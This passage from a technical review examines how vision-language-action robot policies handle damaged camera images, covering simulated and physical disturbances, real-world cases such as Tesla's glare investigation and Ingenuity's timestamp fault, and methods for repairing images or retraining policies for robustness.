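A result of 0 out of 10 doesn't mean that the robot always fails. If its true success rate is $p$, the chance of ten failures in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

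$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.31.$$

A robot that succeeds 31% of the time could still fail all ten trials. Testers would need 72 straight failures to bring the upper limit on the success rate below 5%.

Small samples don't explain the disagreement for π0, however. Under projection, one success in ten gives an interval from about 0.3% to 45%, well below π0's lowest simulated rate of 74.6%, on the long tasks at the medium setting. If the true rate were 74.6%, one success or none would occur about once in 30,000 such tests. Under truncation, the interval's upper limit of 31% is below even the 45% that π0 reached on the long simulated tasks, even though the real task was short.

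The comparisons between disturbances are much less certain. π0's six successes under purple stripes and three under laser stripes could easily come from the same success rate, since chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time. Every model scored zero under both laser blinding and truncation, so the hardware test can't show which is worse. OpenVLA's results are weak evidence for any single disturbance because it failed half the clean trials. If a disturbance had no effect, all five successes would fall in the clean group by chance in 1.6% of such experiments.

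These calculations assume that the ten trials are independent and typical. Ten trials with the same lamp position and background are better evidence about that arrangement than about projected light in general.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The physical disturbances may have been stronger than the simulated ones. Lu and colleagues took their settings from the simulation, but a weight of 0.9 in an image formula doesn't correspond to any particular brightness in a room. Their laser algorithm blends the recorded pattern with the image, so some of the scene stays visible even at the strong setting, while a real laser may hide all of it. A real projector can also make the camera shorten its exposure, which the simulation leaves out.

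A modest error in a disturbance's strength can make a large difference to the result. *RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) dimmed the simulated lamps in LIBERO and processed the images with fixed settings. π0.5 succeeded 60% of the time when the light was between 1/6 and 1/16 of its normal level, but only 4% of the time between 1/16 and 1/45. If Lu and colleagues' physical disturbances were just beyond a similar threshold, π0 could have failed on the real arm even though the simulated images looked almost as bad.

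Truncation may also have damaged the real images differently, because the simulated version takes every row from the current frame, whereas the physical fault can join parts of different frames. Some rows would then be out of date and might show the gripper where it was a moment earlier. Such rows could mislead a policy in the same way as the frozen images that Suh and colleagues tested.

The limited training is another plausible cause, though the lack of variety probably mattered more than the number of demonstrations. An hour of training data holds 120 demonstrations of the block task at 30 seconds each, while LIBERO provides 50 for each of its tasks. But LIBERO has 40 tasks with different objects and layouts, and the real robot learned only one. Training on a single scene does little to teach a policy to ignore changes in the scene's appearance.

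A test with a real FR5 arm supports the idea that more demonstrations help up to a point. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to pick up a bowl and then disturbed its images, motors, surroundings and spoken instructions. Success under these disturbances rose from 37.5% with 25 demonstrations to 60% with 50 and 65% with 100, although π0 succeeded in every undisturbed trial with all three training sets. With about 40 trials per training set, the first increase is probably real, but the second is a difference of about two trials and could be chance. These rates also combine image damage with other faults, so they don't show how much more demonstrations helped against image damage alone.

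Suh and colleagues' experiments suggest that task and training can matter as much as the strength of the damage. They replaced the camera image with black both in simulation and on a real WidowX arm, so the damaged image was the same in both. With the scene camera black from the start, π0.5 succeeded in 29% of simulated episodes but in nine of ten real trials. The tasks and arms differed, as presumably did the training data, and these differences shifted the success rate by about 60 points. Under light projection, π0 did better in simulation than on the real robot, and the gap was larger, at about 80 points. Differences in task, arm and training could explain much of that gap, but perhaps not all of it.

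Lu and colleagues could help separate the explanations with a simple control, applying their simulated truncation to the images from the real Franka arm. If π0 still placed the block, the physical interference must damage the images more than the simulated truncation does, or differently. If π0 failed, the task and the training would be the more likely cause.

### Gaussian noise and covered lenses

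In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Gaussian noise and dirty lenses on a real Astribot S1, a two-armed robot with a camera on its head and one on each wrist. Its four tasks were to move objects, throw a small basketball, pour water and pack a doll into a box. The researchers added noise and defocus blur in software. For two further tests, they put oil or a plastic cover on the lens.

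They compared π0.5 with VLA-Adapter, a smaller model, and StableVLA, a version of VLA-Adapter with an added component meant to filter out disturbances. The table gives success rates averaged over the four tasks, calculated from the published changes. Each task had ten trials per setting. The noise and blur columns also average over three strengths, so they cover 120 trials per model, compared with 40 in the other columns.

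| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Oil | Plastic cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 82.5% | 20.8% | 56.7% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 57.5% | 7.5% | 23.3% | 35.0% | 20.0% |
| StableVLA | 60.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 47.5% |

Gaussian noise harmed all three models the most. It cut π0.5's successes by three quarters, while oil cut them by about a quarter. With this many trials, that difference is too large to be due to chance.

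The disturbances were not equally severe, however. Fu and colleagues used noise levels 2 to 4 on a five-level scale, because every comparison model had failed badly in preliminary tests at high severity. They tested the oil and the cover at only one strength each. The number of affected cameras may also have differed, because noise added in software can reach all three views, while oil affects only the lens it is on. If the wrist cameras stayed clean, the policy could have used them in place of the smeared view.

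π0.5 also did much worse under this noise than in simulation. In the image-corruption library that Fu and colleagues used, levels 2 to 4 correspond to standard deviations of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.26 on the 0–1 scale. Their average energy is close to that of the 0.20 noise in Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues' simulated test, where π0.5 kept 97% of its successes. On the Astribot it kept 25%. Software generated the noise in both tests, so this gap can't come from a poor model of the physical fault. The image size at which each team added the noise may matter, since shrinking a picture averages some of the noise away. The Astribot tasks may also need finer visual detail, and the robot had only 200 to 1,000 demonstrations per task to learn from.

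The Astribot test shows how a real robot behaves when its policy receives noisy images, but noise added in software differs from the noise a real camera produces.

Guo and colleagues also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 70 grey levels to the camera images for their real arm, and in other trials turned a tenth of the pixels black or white. They pooled the results with those for blur, colour changes, rotation and shifts, so there is no separate figure for noise on the real arm. In simulation, where they reported each disturbance separately, π0's success fell from 96% to 51% under Gaussian noise and to 21% with the black and white pixels. OpenVLA instead did worse under Gaussian noise, succeeding less than 1% of the time, compared with 22% with the black and white pixels.

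### Darkness and an added lamp

Low light is a more realistic test of electronic noise, because the sensor itself produces the noise. Liu and colleagues dimmed the light around a real two-armed robot that ran π0.5 on four tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking up a flower. The average success rate fell from 76.5% in normal light to 0% in low light.

This zero is far more certain than a zero from ten trials. All the published rates are even percentages, which fits 50 trials per task. If there were 200 low-light trials in total, the upper limit on the average success rate would be about 2%.

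The result applies to a robot whose image processing doesn't adapt to the light, because Liu and colleagues kept the processing settings constant in this condition. The ordinary cameras in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* compensated for most of a similar change. When Liu and colleagues instead combined several raw frames to reduce noise and adjusted brightness and colour for each scene, π0.5 succeeded 66.5% of the time in the same low light. The sensor had therefore recorded most of what the robot needed, but the fixed processing didn't make it usable.

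The hardware test doesn't separate the effects of dark pixels and noise. In simulation, Liu and colleagues varied the two independently and found that exposure, the overall brightness of the image, mattered most. With the brightness restored, VLA models tolerated mild noise but quickly got worse once the noise became moderate.

Guo and colleagues instead placed a neon lamp in the scene. They attribute the resulting failures to images that looked too different from the 25 demonstrations per task. When they varied the strength and direction of the lamp in simulation, π0 lost less than two points. They report the real-lamp trials together with trials that added irrelevant objects, so the size of the lamp's own effect is unknown.

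### How the robots failed

Lu and colleagues observed four kinds of failure on the Franka arm:

- The gripper opened unexpectedly and dropped the object.
- The arm or gripper collided with objects or with its surroundings.
- The arm picked up the wrong object.
- The arm moved erratically.

They don't report how often each kind of failure occurred or which disturbance caused it. Their list also covers attacks on the microphone, so some of the failures may have had nothing to do with the camera.

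Suh and colleagues' simulated tests suggest one way a drop can happen. On clean images, π0.5 and GR00T closed the gripper around the time of the grasp and kept it closed until the task was complete. With a black image, they switched between opening and closing much more often, and one command to open can be enough to drop the object.

Some failures that Guo and colleagues describe suggest that the policy misjudged the state of the task. When blur hid the point where a piece of bread touched the plate, the robot kept trying to grasp the bread after putting it down. Under changed lighting, the arm occasionally moved straight down towards the table, which Guo and colleagues attribute to shadows that altered the apparent depth.

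A successful trial can also include a dangerous movement. With a black scene camera, Suh and colleagues' robot put the block in the bowl in nine real trials, but in two of them it touched something other than the block. This never happened on clean images. When the wrist camera was black, the robot failed every trial with or without proprioception. The joint closest to its mechanical limit typically stayed about 10 degrees away from it with proprioception, but less than half a degree away without it.

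In simulation, frozen images pushed the arms towards their joint limits much more often than black images did, but the real arm didn't show this difference consistently. Suh and colleagues ran only ten trials per condition, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The WidowX also has different joints from the simulated Franka arm.

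## Failures recorded in deployed machines

Car makers in the United States have to report certain crashes and defects to a regulator, so most public records of camera faults in everyday use concern cars. An unusually detailed account of a lost image comes from a helicopter on Mars. Investigators could not set the strength of the fault or repeat the trip with a clean image in any of these cases.

### Glare and Tesla's driving software

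Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes using only cameras to see the road, while a human driver must pay attention and take over when necessary. On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into four FSD crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), one car killed a pedestrian and another crash caused a reported injury. The investigation has since grown, as NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) shows:

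| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
| Crashes | 4 | 9, and 6 more to examine |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Alleged defect | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | FSD does not detect that its vision has degraded and warn the driver |

NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). The analysis was apparently still under way after mid-October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it, and no recall seems to have followed so far.

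The alleged defect now concerns whether the car detects when its cameras' view has degraded. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to do this. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect the glare or dust, or alerted the driver only immediately before the impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's replies, and in each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

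A warning just before impact is almost useless at motorway speed. At 29 metres per second (65 mph), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 44 metres before braking. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 60 metres. To stop before a stationary obstacle, the driver needs the warning at least 104 metres away, about 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it.

More sensitive detection would give earlier warnings but also more false ones. Suppose severe glare occurs in one minute out of every 1,000, and the detector wrongly reports it in 1% of clear minutes. The driver would get about ten false alarms for every real case of glare, and may learn to ignore the alerts. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how long its software takes to recognise reduced visibility and alert the driver, and what Tesla has done to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*).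 NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

Tesla began developing an improved detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It might not have prevented them, since an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to act on it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

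Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. If the name means that FSD uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a finished image, the technique could preserve contrast that image processing would otherwise remove. It couldn't restore detail where the photosites had saturated. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its tests of the technique and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash.

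These crashes show that FSD can fail in poor visibility without warning the driver in time. They are weaker evidence about light patches, because NHTSA groups glare with fog and dust and doesn't say how many of the nine crashes involved each.

### One lost image on Mars

NASA's helicopter Ingenuity had to fly itself, because radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. On its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, it lost a single camera image and then swung back and forth until shortly before it landed. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by Ingenuity's chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains how this happened.

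Ingenuity measured its own acceleration and rotation, and added up these measurements to estimate its position, speed and tilt. Small errors add up too. For example, an error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts the estimated position off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 18 metres after a minute. A camera pointing at the ground therefore provided corrections 30 times a second. For each image, the navigation software took three steps:

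1. It read the timestamp to find out when the camera had taken the image.
2. It predicted where rocks, sand ripples and other features from earlier images should appear at that moment.
3. It compared the prediction with the actual image and used the difference to correct its estimates of position, speed and tilt.

About 54 seconds into the flight, a fault in image delivery caused the loss of one image. The gap probably mattered little, since the next image was due a thirtieth of a second later. But every later image arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. The software therefore compared each image with a prediction for the wrong moment, treated the mismatch as an error in its estimates, and corrected them. The flight controller, which adjusted its commands 500 times a second, responded to these false corrections by tilting the helicopter.

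NASA does not give the size of the timing error. If it was one thirtieth of a second, the helicopter would have moved 13 cm at its planned speed of 4 metres per second. Tilting at 20 degrees per second at its planned height of 10 metres would have shifted the view by 12 cm in the same time. The false error would have changed whenever the helicopter tilted, so each correction would have led to another.

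A simpler example shows how wrong timing can cause an oscillation. Suppose an aircraft is 10 cm off course and the controller removes the full measured error at each step. With a current measurement, the error drops to zero after one step. If the measurement is one step old but the controller treats it as current, the error runs

$$10,\; 10,\; 0,\; -10,\; -10,\; 0,\; 10,\; \dots$$

and the aircraft swings from side to side forever, although every measurement was accurate when the sensor took it.

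Ingenuity tilted by more than 20 degrees and its power consumption spiked, but it landed within about 5 metres of its target. Grip gives two main reasons. The engineers had designed the controller to stay stable despite considerable errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed the helicopter to stop using camera images in the last part of the descent, so that its motion estimates would stay smooth. Once it made that switch, it stopped swinging and levelled out.

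The flight is good evidence of the cause. Ingenuity flew normally for most of its first 150 metres, began to swing towards the end of that leg, when the timestamps went wrong, and steadied when the software stopped using the images. For a few seconds, it flew better with no images than with mistimed ones. Suh and colleagues found something similar with robot arms, which often did better with a black image than with a frozen one. Over a longer flight, Ingenuity would have drifted too far without its camera.

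A test that blacks out one frame would probably have missed this weakness. IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly* gives the planned flight time as 140 seconds. If Ingenuity kept to that plan, roughly 2,000 later images may have had intact pixels but wrong timestamps. To reproduce the fault, testers would have to change the images' timestamps. Ingenuity's conventional navigation algorithm relied on those timestamps. A VLA policy that doesn't use them wouldn't fail in quite the same way, but it could still treat an old image as current.

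### Blank rearview cameras

In September 2026, General Motors recalled 306,511 Buicks and Chevrolets because their rearview cameras can show a distorted picture or none at all. According to Daily Voice's *Rearview Camera Issues Prompt Recall Of 300K+ Buick, Chevy Vehicles* (2026), a cleaning treatment during production could weaken the adhesive in some cameras. GM identified 33,365 complaints that may be connected to the fault, equal to about 11% of the recalled cars if each complaint came from a different one. GM had closed an investigation in September 2025 because it saw no trend, and opened another in March 2026 after more claims came in. A camera fault can therefore take many months to identify even when drivers can see it on a screen.

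A second recall in 2026 covered about 955,000 Fiat Chrysler vehicles because their radio software can keep the backup camera's picture from reaching the driver's screen (*FCA Recalls 955,000 Vehicles For Backup Camera Image Failures*). The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

In both cases, a driver relied on the picture, and neither recall notice, as reported, mentions software that used it to steer or brake. A driver who sees a blank screen knows that something is wrong and can look over a shoulder, but a policy that receives a black image will still output an action unless its designers have provided for the fault. These recalls are evidence that cameras and their connections fail in ordinary use, but they provide little evidence of what a robot would do next.

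Recalls don't give a reliable count of dead cameras. All new passenger vehicles in the United States have needed a rearview camera since May 2018, and a blank screen can trigger a recall even if the camera works, according to Motor1's *The Screenification Of Cars Is Creating A New Problem* (2026). Motor1 counted roughly 30 active US recalls for display problems, covering about 3.8 million vehicles, and attributes many of the camera problems to the software between camera and screen. In a car with such a fault, driving software that takes its images directly from the camera might still receive them intact.

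### Noise and darkness

No investigator or manufacturer in these cases attributed an accident to electronic noise in the image, but noise could have contributed without being identified. It is much harder to identify afterwards than a blank screen because it leaves no broken part to inspect. It also does the most harm in the dark, where low contrast and motion blur make objects harder to detect too, so a report may give only darkness as the cause.

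Saved video may not show the noise that was in the driving software's input. Noise reduction and compression can remove much of it from the recording. The viewer's eye also averages over successive frames, so a pedestrian may be easy to see in the video but hard to detect in any single frame. An investigator would need the raw sensor data to measure the noise, but NHTSA asked Tesla for video and vehicle logs without specifically requesting raw data.

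NHTSA's investigation might also exclude a crash on a dark road without fog, dust or glare, even if the image was too noisy for FSD to detect an obstacle. The agency's definitions limit "reduced visibility" to conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and a footnote lists darkness as a condition that headlights may clear.

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD switched on. The scene was dark, but it also had flares, flashing emergency lights and an unusual arrangement of cones, so several explanations remain possible. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, or that any problem with the cameras' view caused the crash.

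### Faults without accidents

To find out how much glare raises the risk of a crash, NHTSA would have to compare two rates:

$$\text{relative risk} = \frac{\text{crashes in glare} \,/\, \text{miles in glare}}{\text{crashes in clear conditions} \,/\, \text{miles in clear conditions}}.$$

NHTSA's published documents on the investigation contain none of these four numbers. The 3.2 million vehicles can't be used in place of mileage, because many owners may rarely or never use FSD. Even if all nine crashes had involved glare, the crash risk per encounter would be about 1 in 1,100 if FSD had driven into severe glare 10,000 times, and about 1 in 1.1 million if it had done so 10 million times. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would show how many miles were driven with FSD but not how many of those were in glare.

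If the sun blinds the cameras but the driver takes over in time, the event doesn't appear among the nine crashes, so the record contains only cases in which both the software and the driver failed. These failures may not be independent, because the same low sun can dazzle the driver. A fully driverless car could crash far more often under the same glare, or less often if its designers made it slow down whenever glare blinded its cameras.

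Some crashes are probably missing too. Seven of the nine came from mandatory crash reports or the media, and two came from Tesla during the investigation. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. The definition of a relevant crash has also changed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) included crashes in which FSD had been active in the 30 seconds before impact, while the 2026 request covers only the last 15. A crash 20 seconds after the driver took over would count only under the first definition.

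Physical evidence can be scarce even when engineers monitor a machine closely. The pictures that revealed severe damage to Ingenuity's rotor blades reached Earth six days after its 72nd and last flight. In NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World*, an investigator notes that there were no black boxes or eyewitnesses.

Finding out what would have happened with a clean image is harder still. Tesla could remove the glare from the recorded video and run FSD on it again, but wherever the image was saturated, someone would have to guess what the camera would have seen. If FSD then braked earlier, every later frame would also be wrong, because the camera would have been farther back than in the recording. A simulator could generate new views as the car moved, but the result would depend on how accurately engineers had reconstructed the road, the other vehicles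 and the driver's reactions.

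## Repairing images and retraining policies

Engineers have two main ways to help a robot cope with damaged images. They can use software to repair each image before the policy receives it, or train the policy further to handle the damage. The results also help show how the damage causes failures. If a repair restores success, the damaged image must still have contained most of the information the robot needed, in a form the policy couldn't use. If the same training helps with missing lines but not with projected light, the two probably cause failures in different ways, unless the training covered one of them poorly.

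### A network that restores frames

Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues put a repair network, the Corruption Restoration Transformer (CRT), between the camera and the policy. The CRT takes one damaged frame and outputs an estimate of the clean one. The policy stays the same.

To train the CRT, they recorded one successful episode of each task, ten in LIBERO and fifty in Meta-World, and damaged the frames with the noise, lines, square and water drops that they later used in the tests. The LIBERO set has 27,310 pairs of damaged and clean frames. That is 2,731 per episode, so each frame probably appears several times with different damage. Training minimises

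$$L = 10\,L_1 + (1-\mathrm{SSIM}) + 0.05\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

$L_1$ is the absolute difference between restored and clean pixel values. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of the two images and equals 1 if they are identical. $L_{\text{adv}}$ falls when a second network classifies the restored frame as clean, which discourages blurry results. Its low weight limits how far the CRT can depart from the true pixels to make a frame look realistic.

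The table gives success rates with the CRT in place and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from the same test without it.

| Damage | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | SmolVLA, LIBERO-10 | SmolVLA, Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% (−1) | 33% (−10) | 47% (−11) |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.20$ | 79% (−8) | 4% (−9) | 34.6% (+7) |
| Water drops | 87% (+19) | 15% (+4) | 43.3% (+3) |
| Black square in the centre | 89% (+24) | 11% (−5) | 40.6% (+8) |
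| Black lines over 20% of the frame | 89% (+27) | 15% (+14) | 41.4% (+21) |
| Black lines over 50% of the frame | 87% (+85) | 3% (+3) | 32.2% (+12) |

The most striking result is π0.5's rise from 2% to 87% with half the frame missing. The surviving half must have contained nearly everything needed to reconstruct a usable picture. Most of the lost lines probably have an intact neighbour from which the CRT can fill the gap. π0.5 therefore failed under black lines mainly because it couldn't use a striped image.

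Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues conclude that the CRT brings large models such as π0.5 to within 1–3% of their clean performance. This is roughly true of the lines, the square and the drops, but not of noise, where success fell from 87% to 79% with the CRT. They list this fall as a recovery. With 100 episodes per condition, the drop could be chance, but SmolVLA also did worse with the CRT under noise on LIBERO. One possible reason is that removing noise also smooths away fine detail that the policy could still use. On Meta-World, where they trained a separate CRT on larger images, restoration helped against noise.

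SmolVLA also paid a high price on clean images. Every training pair had a damaged input, so nothing taught the CRT to leave a good frame alone. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues suggest switching it on only when software detects damage. Without such a switch, restoration raises average success only if damage is common enough. If the CRT costs $c$ points on clean images and gains $g$ points on damaged ones, the share of damaged episodes must exceed

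$$\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

The figure is about 1% for π0.5 with the heavy black lines. For SmolVLA on Meta-World, it is 34% with the lighter lines and 77% with water drops.

### Filling a hole

When a hole covers an object completely, a network can only infer the object from the rest of the picture and from its training data. Suppose a black square hides a dark bowl (pixel value 40) on a lighter table (160). In the training frames, the bowl stood equally often in each of three places behind the square, and the visible part of the frame gives no clue to which. A pixel at any of these places therefore belongs to the table in two cases out of three. Painting it as table gives an average absolute error of 40, while painting it as bowl gives 80, so a network that minimises $L_1$ alone paints an empty table. With squared error, the best value is the average, 120, which produces three faint bowls. The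 adversarial loss may not help, because an empty table also looks realistic.

Yet π0.5 with the CRT did as well on images with the square as on clean ones. In LIBERO, the objects in a given task start in similar places in every episode, and the CRT had seen a successful episode of every task in the test. It could probably fill in the covered area from what it had learned about each scene. Testers could find out how much it relied on this by moving the bowl somewhere new behind the square, or by using tasks the CRT had never seen.

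A robot can also move to get a better view. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, tested this against adversarial patches in face recognition and object detection. One network combines the current image with what it has gathered from earlier views. A second network chooses where the camera should go next, ideally to the view that most reduces the uncertainty about the object:

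$$H(y \mid b_{t-1}) - H(y \mid b_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $y$ is the correct label, $b_{t-1}$ is the summary of earlier views and $o_t$ is the new image. Wu and colleagues report that the method cut the average success rate of attacks not used in its training by 95%, without losing accuracy on clean scenes. But the camera moved only to recognise something, while a robot arm must also finish its task.

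Turning the camera slightly can reveal a bowl hidden by a spot on the lens, because the spot moves with the camera and the bowl doesn't. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues therefore go too far in ruling out camera movement as a remedy for faults in the camera itself. Moving can't help in this way if the camera is fixed to a wall or the fault covers the whole frame. For a black square on a wrist camera, moving could be safer than using a network that fills in the hidden area with a prediction.

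### Retraining on sensor attacks

Retraining requires no extra network while the robot is working. Lu and colleagues trained VLA models on clean LIBERO data, then continued training on a mixture in which 30% of the data was damaged. They chose the damage at random from their six simulated camera attacks, at weak to strong settings. They call this adversarial training, although they didn't search for the perturbations that harmed each policy most.

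The next table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites after retraining, at the medium setting, with the change in points in brackets.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% (−3) | 96% (−1) | 92% (−2) |
| Laser stripes | 68% (+44) | 96% (+6) | 92% (+1) |
| Blur | 44% (+44) | 97% (+28) | 93% (+4) |
| Purple stripes | 62% (+19) | 96% (+1) | 92% (+1) |
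| Laser blinding | 70% (+18) | 97% (+2) | 92% (0) |
| Truncated frames | 16% (+11) | 93% (+19) | 91% (+7) |
| Light projection | 45% (+3) | 96% (0) | 92% (+1) |

OpenVLA is the most informative case because it had the most room to improve. Retraining almost removed the harm from laser blinding and laser stripes but made little difference under light projection. On the long tasks, success rose from 16% to 42% under laser blinding but fell from 14% to 12% under projection. All three disturbances add light, so the added light alone doesn't explain the difference.

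The way Lu and colleagues simulate the disturbances suggests an explanation. Their laser blinding blends the image with a pre-recorded pattern, and their laser stripes always cross the middle third of the frame. A policy can learn to ignore a pattern that stays in the same place. The projected picture can change position and contains shapes that the policy might mistake for objects. Lu and colleagues didn't test this, but they could by training OpenVLA with the projection always in one place.

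Truncated frames also remained difficult for OpenVLA, while OpenVLA-OFT recovered almost completely. Its second camera and joint measurements may help it work out where the shifted objects really are.

Retraining lowered OpenVLA's score on clean images by about three points and changed π0-fast's average by less than one. π0 appears to have dropped 7.8 points on the long tasks, from 85.2% to 77.4%, but the 85.2% probably comes from an earlier publication. In Lu and colleagues' own tests before retraining, π0 succeeded in 76% to 83% of long tasks under the weak disturbances, so the actual drop may be smaller.

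All six disturbances in the test had also been in the training mixture, so the table doesn't show how the models would cope with a new one, although Lu and colleagues describe the result as robustness to "out-of-distribution" disturbances. The published tests on the real arm cover only the models before retraining. Those models did much worse there than in simulation, so the gains in the table may not carry over to the real arm.

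### RobustVLA

A random mixture gives every kind of damage equal weight, even if the policy already copes with some of them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, instead let the policy's errors guide the choice. Their method, RobustVLA, requires the policy to produce the same action for a damaged input as for the clean one. At training step $n$, it picks the perturbation $i$ with the highest value of

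$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}.$$

Here $r_i$ measures how much the perturbation increases the policy's error, $n_i$ is the number of times training has used it, and $\alpha$ is 1. The second term makes training return to perturbations it has rarely used. After 1,000 steps, this term adds 0.13 for a perturbation used 400 times and 0.83 for one used 10 times.

RobustVLA then adds adversarial training in the usual sense, using two optimised perturbations. A gradient search changes each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels to increase the policy's error, and a second search disturbs the actions in the training data.

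The table gives average success on LIBERO. "Random mix" is a version of π0 trained on randomly chosen input perturbations without the other parts of the method.

| Damage | π0 | π0, random mix | π0, RobustVLA | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 94.8% | 95.5% | – | – |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 70$ grey levels | 51.4% | 64.1% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 60.9% |
| 10% black or white pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 93.8% | 21.6% | 68.9% |
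| Motion blur | 93.7% | 88.7% | 95.5% | 59.3% | 80.9% |
| Altered colours | 61.7% | 54.0% | 69.5% | 31.0% | 38.1% |
| Changed lighting | 94.3% | 89.0% | 95.6% | 64.4% | 64.9% |

For π0, RobustVLA almost eliminated the harm from Gaussian noise and faulty pixels, while lowering the score on clean images by half a point. The noisy images must therefore have contained enough information for the tasks, even when the noise had a standard deviation of 70 grey levels. Guo and colleagues give no clean-image score for OpenVLA alongside these results, so RobustVLA's effect on that score is unknown.

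Performance under altered colours improved much less, by 7 to 8 points for both models. RobustVLA's training may have included too little colour variation. Altered colours probably don't destroy information the robot needs, because when Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on strongly altered colours, it did about as well under their coloured spotlights as in normal light.

Guo and colleagues also tested BYOVLA, which repairs images while the robot works. It looks for the parts of an image that affect the policy most and uses other large models to edit out irrelevant ones. BYOVLA raised π0's success rate by 7 points under noise and by 22 points with faulty pixels, but lowered it by 7.5 points with altered colours and by less than one point on clean images. Its computation took more than nine minutes per episode, about 50 times as long as RobustVLA's 11 seconds.

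In the bowl task on the real FR5 arm, RobustVLA succeeded in 92.5% of disturbed trials after 25 demonstrations, compared with 65% for π0 after 100. Neither model has a separate result for image damage.

### STRONG-VLA

Xie and colleagues argue that training on clean images conflicts with training on damaged ones, because a policy does better on clean images by attending to fine detail and on damaged images by ignoring it. Their method, STRONG-VLA, therefore trains the policy in two stages. The first lasts 50,000 steps and introduces damaged instructions and then damaged images, with increasing severity. For noise, severity is the L2 norm of the change divided by the L2 norm of the clean image. For occlusion, it is the share of the image covered. The second stage lasts 8,000 steps and uses only clean data, at a tenth of the original learning rate.

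The next table compares average success for OpenVLA under visual damage. The held-back damage was noise that changed from frame to frame.

| Training | Damage types used in training | Held-back damage |
|---|---|---|
| No robustness training | 47.0% | 68.6% |
| First stage only | 45.0% | 64.8% |
| Clean and damaged data mixed in one stage | 51.1% | 67.4% |
| Both stages | 51.3% | 68.6% |

For images, two-stage training barely outperformed the mixture. Xie and colleagues' own measurements also show little sign of conflict between training on clean and damaged images. They compared the directions in which clean and damaged data would push the network's parameters, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. For visual damage, the original OpenVLA scored 0.51, so training on either kind of data should also help somewhat with the other. For damaged instructions,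 it scored 0.09, and two-stage training did outperform the mixture.

The gains also depended on the kind of damage. At moderate severity, average success under occlusion rose by 5 points for OpenVLA and by 4 for π0. Under Gaussian noise, neither changed by more than half a point, but both had already performed well at this noise level. On clean images, OpenVLA lost 1 point and OpenVLA-OFT 0.75, while π0 gained 2.75.

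Under stronger noise, with a standard deviation of 70 grey levels, OpenVLA scored 1% when trained with STRONG-VLA and 61% with RobustVLA. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to the stronger noise RobustVLA uses in training. A policy that handles mild noise may still fail under strong noise. The outcome also depends on the model, since π0 reached 81% with STRONG-VLA.

With altered colours, the ranking seems to reverse. In the published comparison, OpenVLA scores 69% with STRONG-VLA, 38% with RobustVLA and 31% with neither. But the last two figures match Guo and colleagues' to the decimal, so Xie and colleagues probably copied them. In another of Xie and colleagues' tests with altered colours, OpenVLA scored 66.5% before any robustness training and 68.25% afterwards. Most of STRONG-VLA's apparent lead could therefore come from milder colour changes in their tests.

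They also tested OpenVLA-OFT on a real AIRBOT arm, with ten trials for each of two tasks. STRONG-VLA raised successes from 6 to 12 out of 20 with altered colours and from 12 to 14 with changing noise, but lowered them from 18 to 16 on clean images. All three differences could be due to chance.

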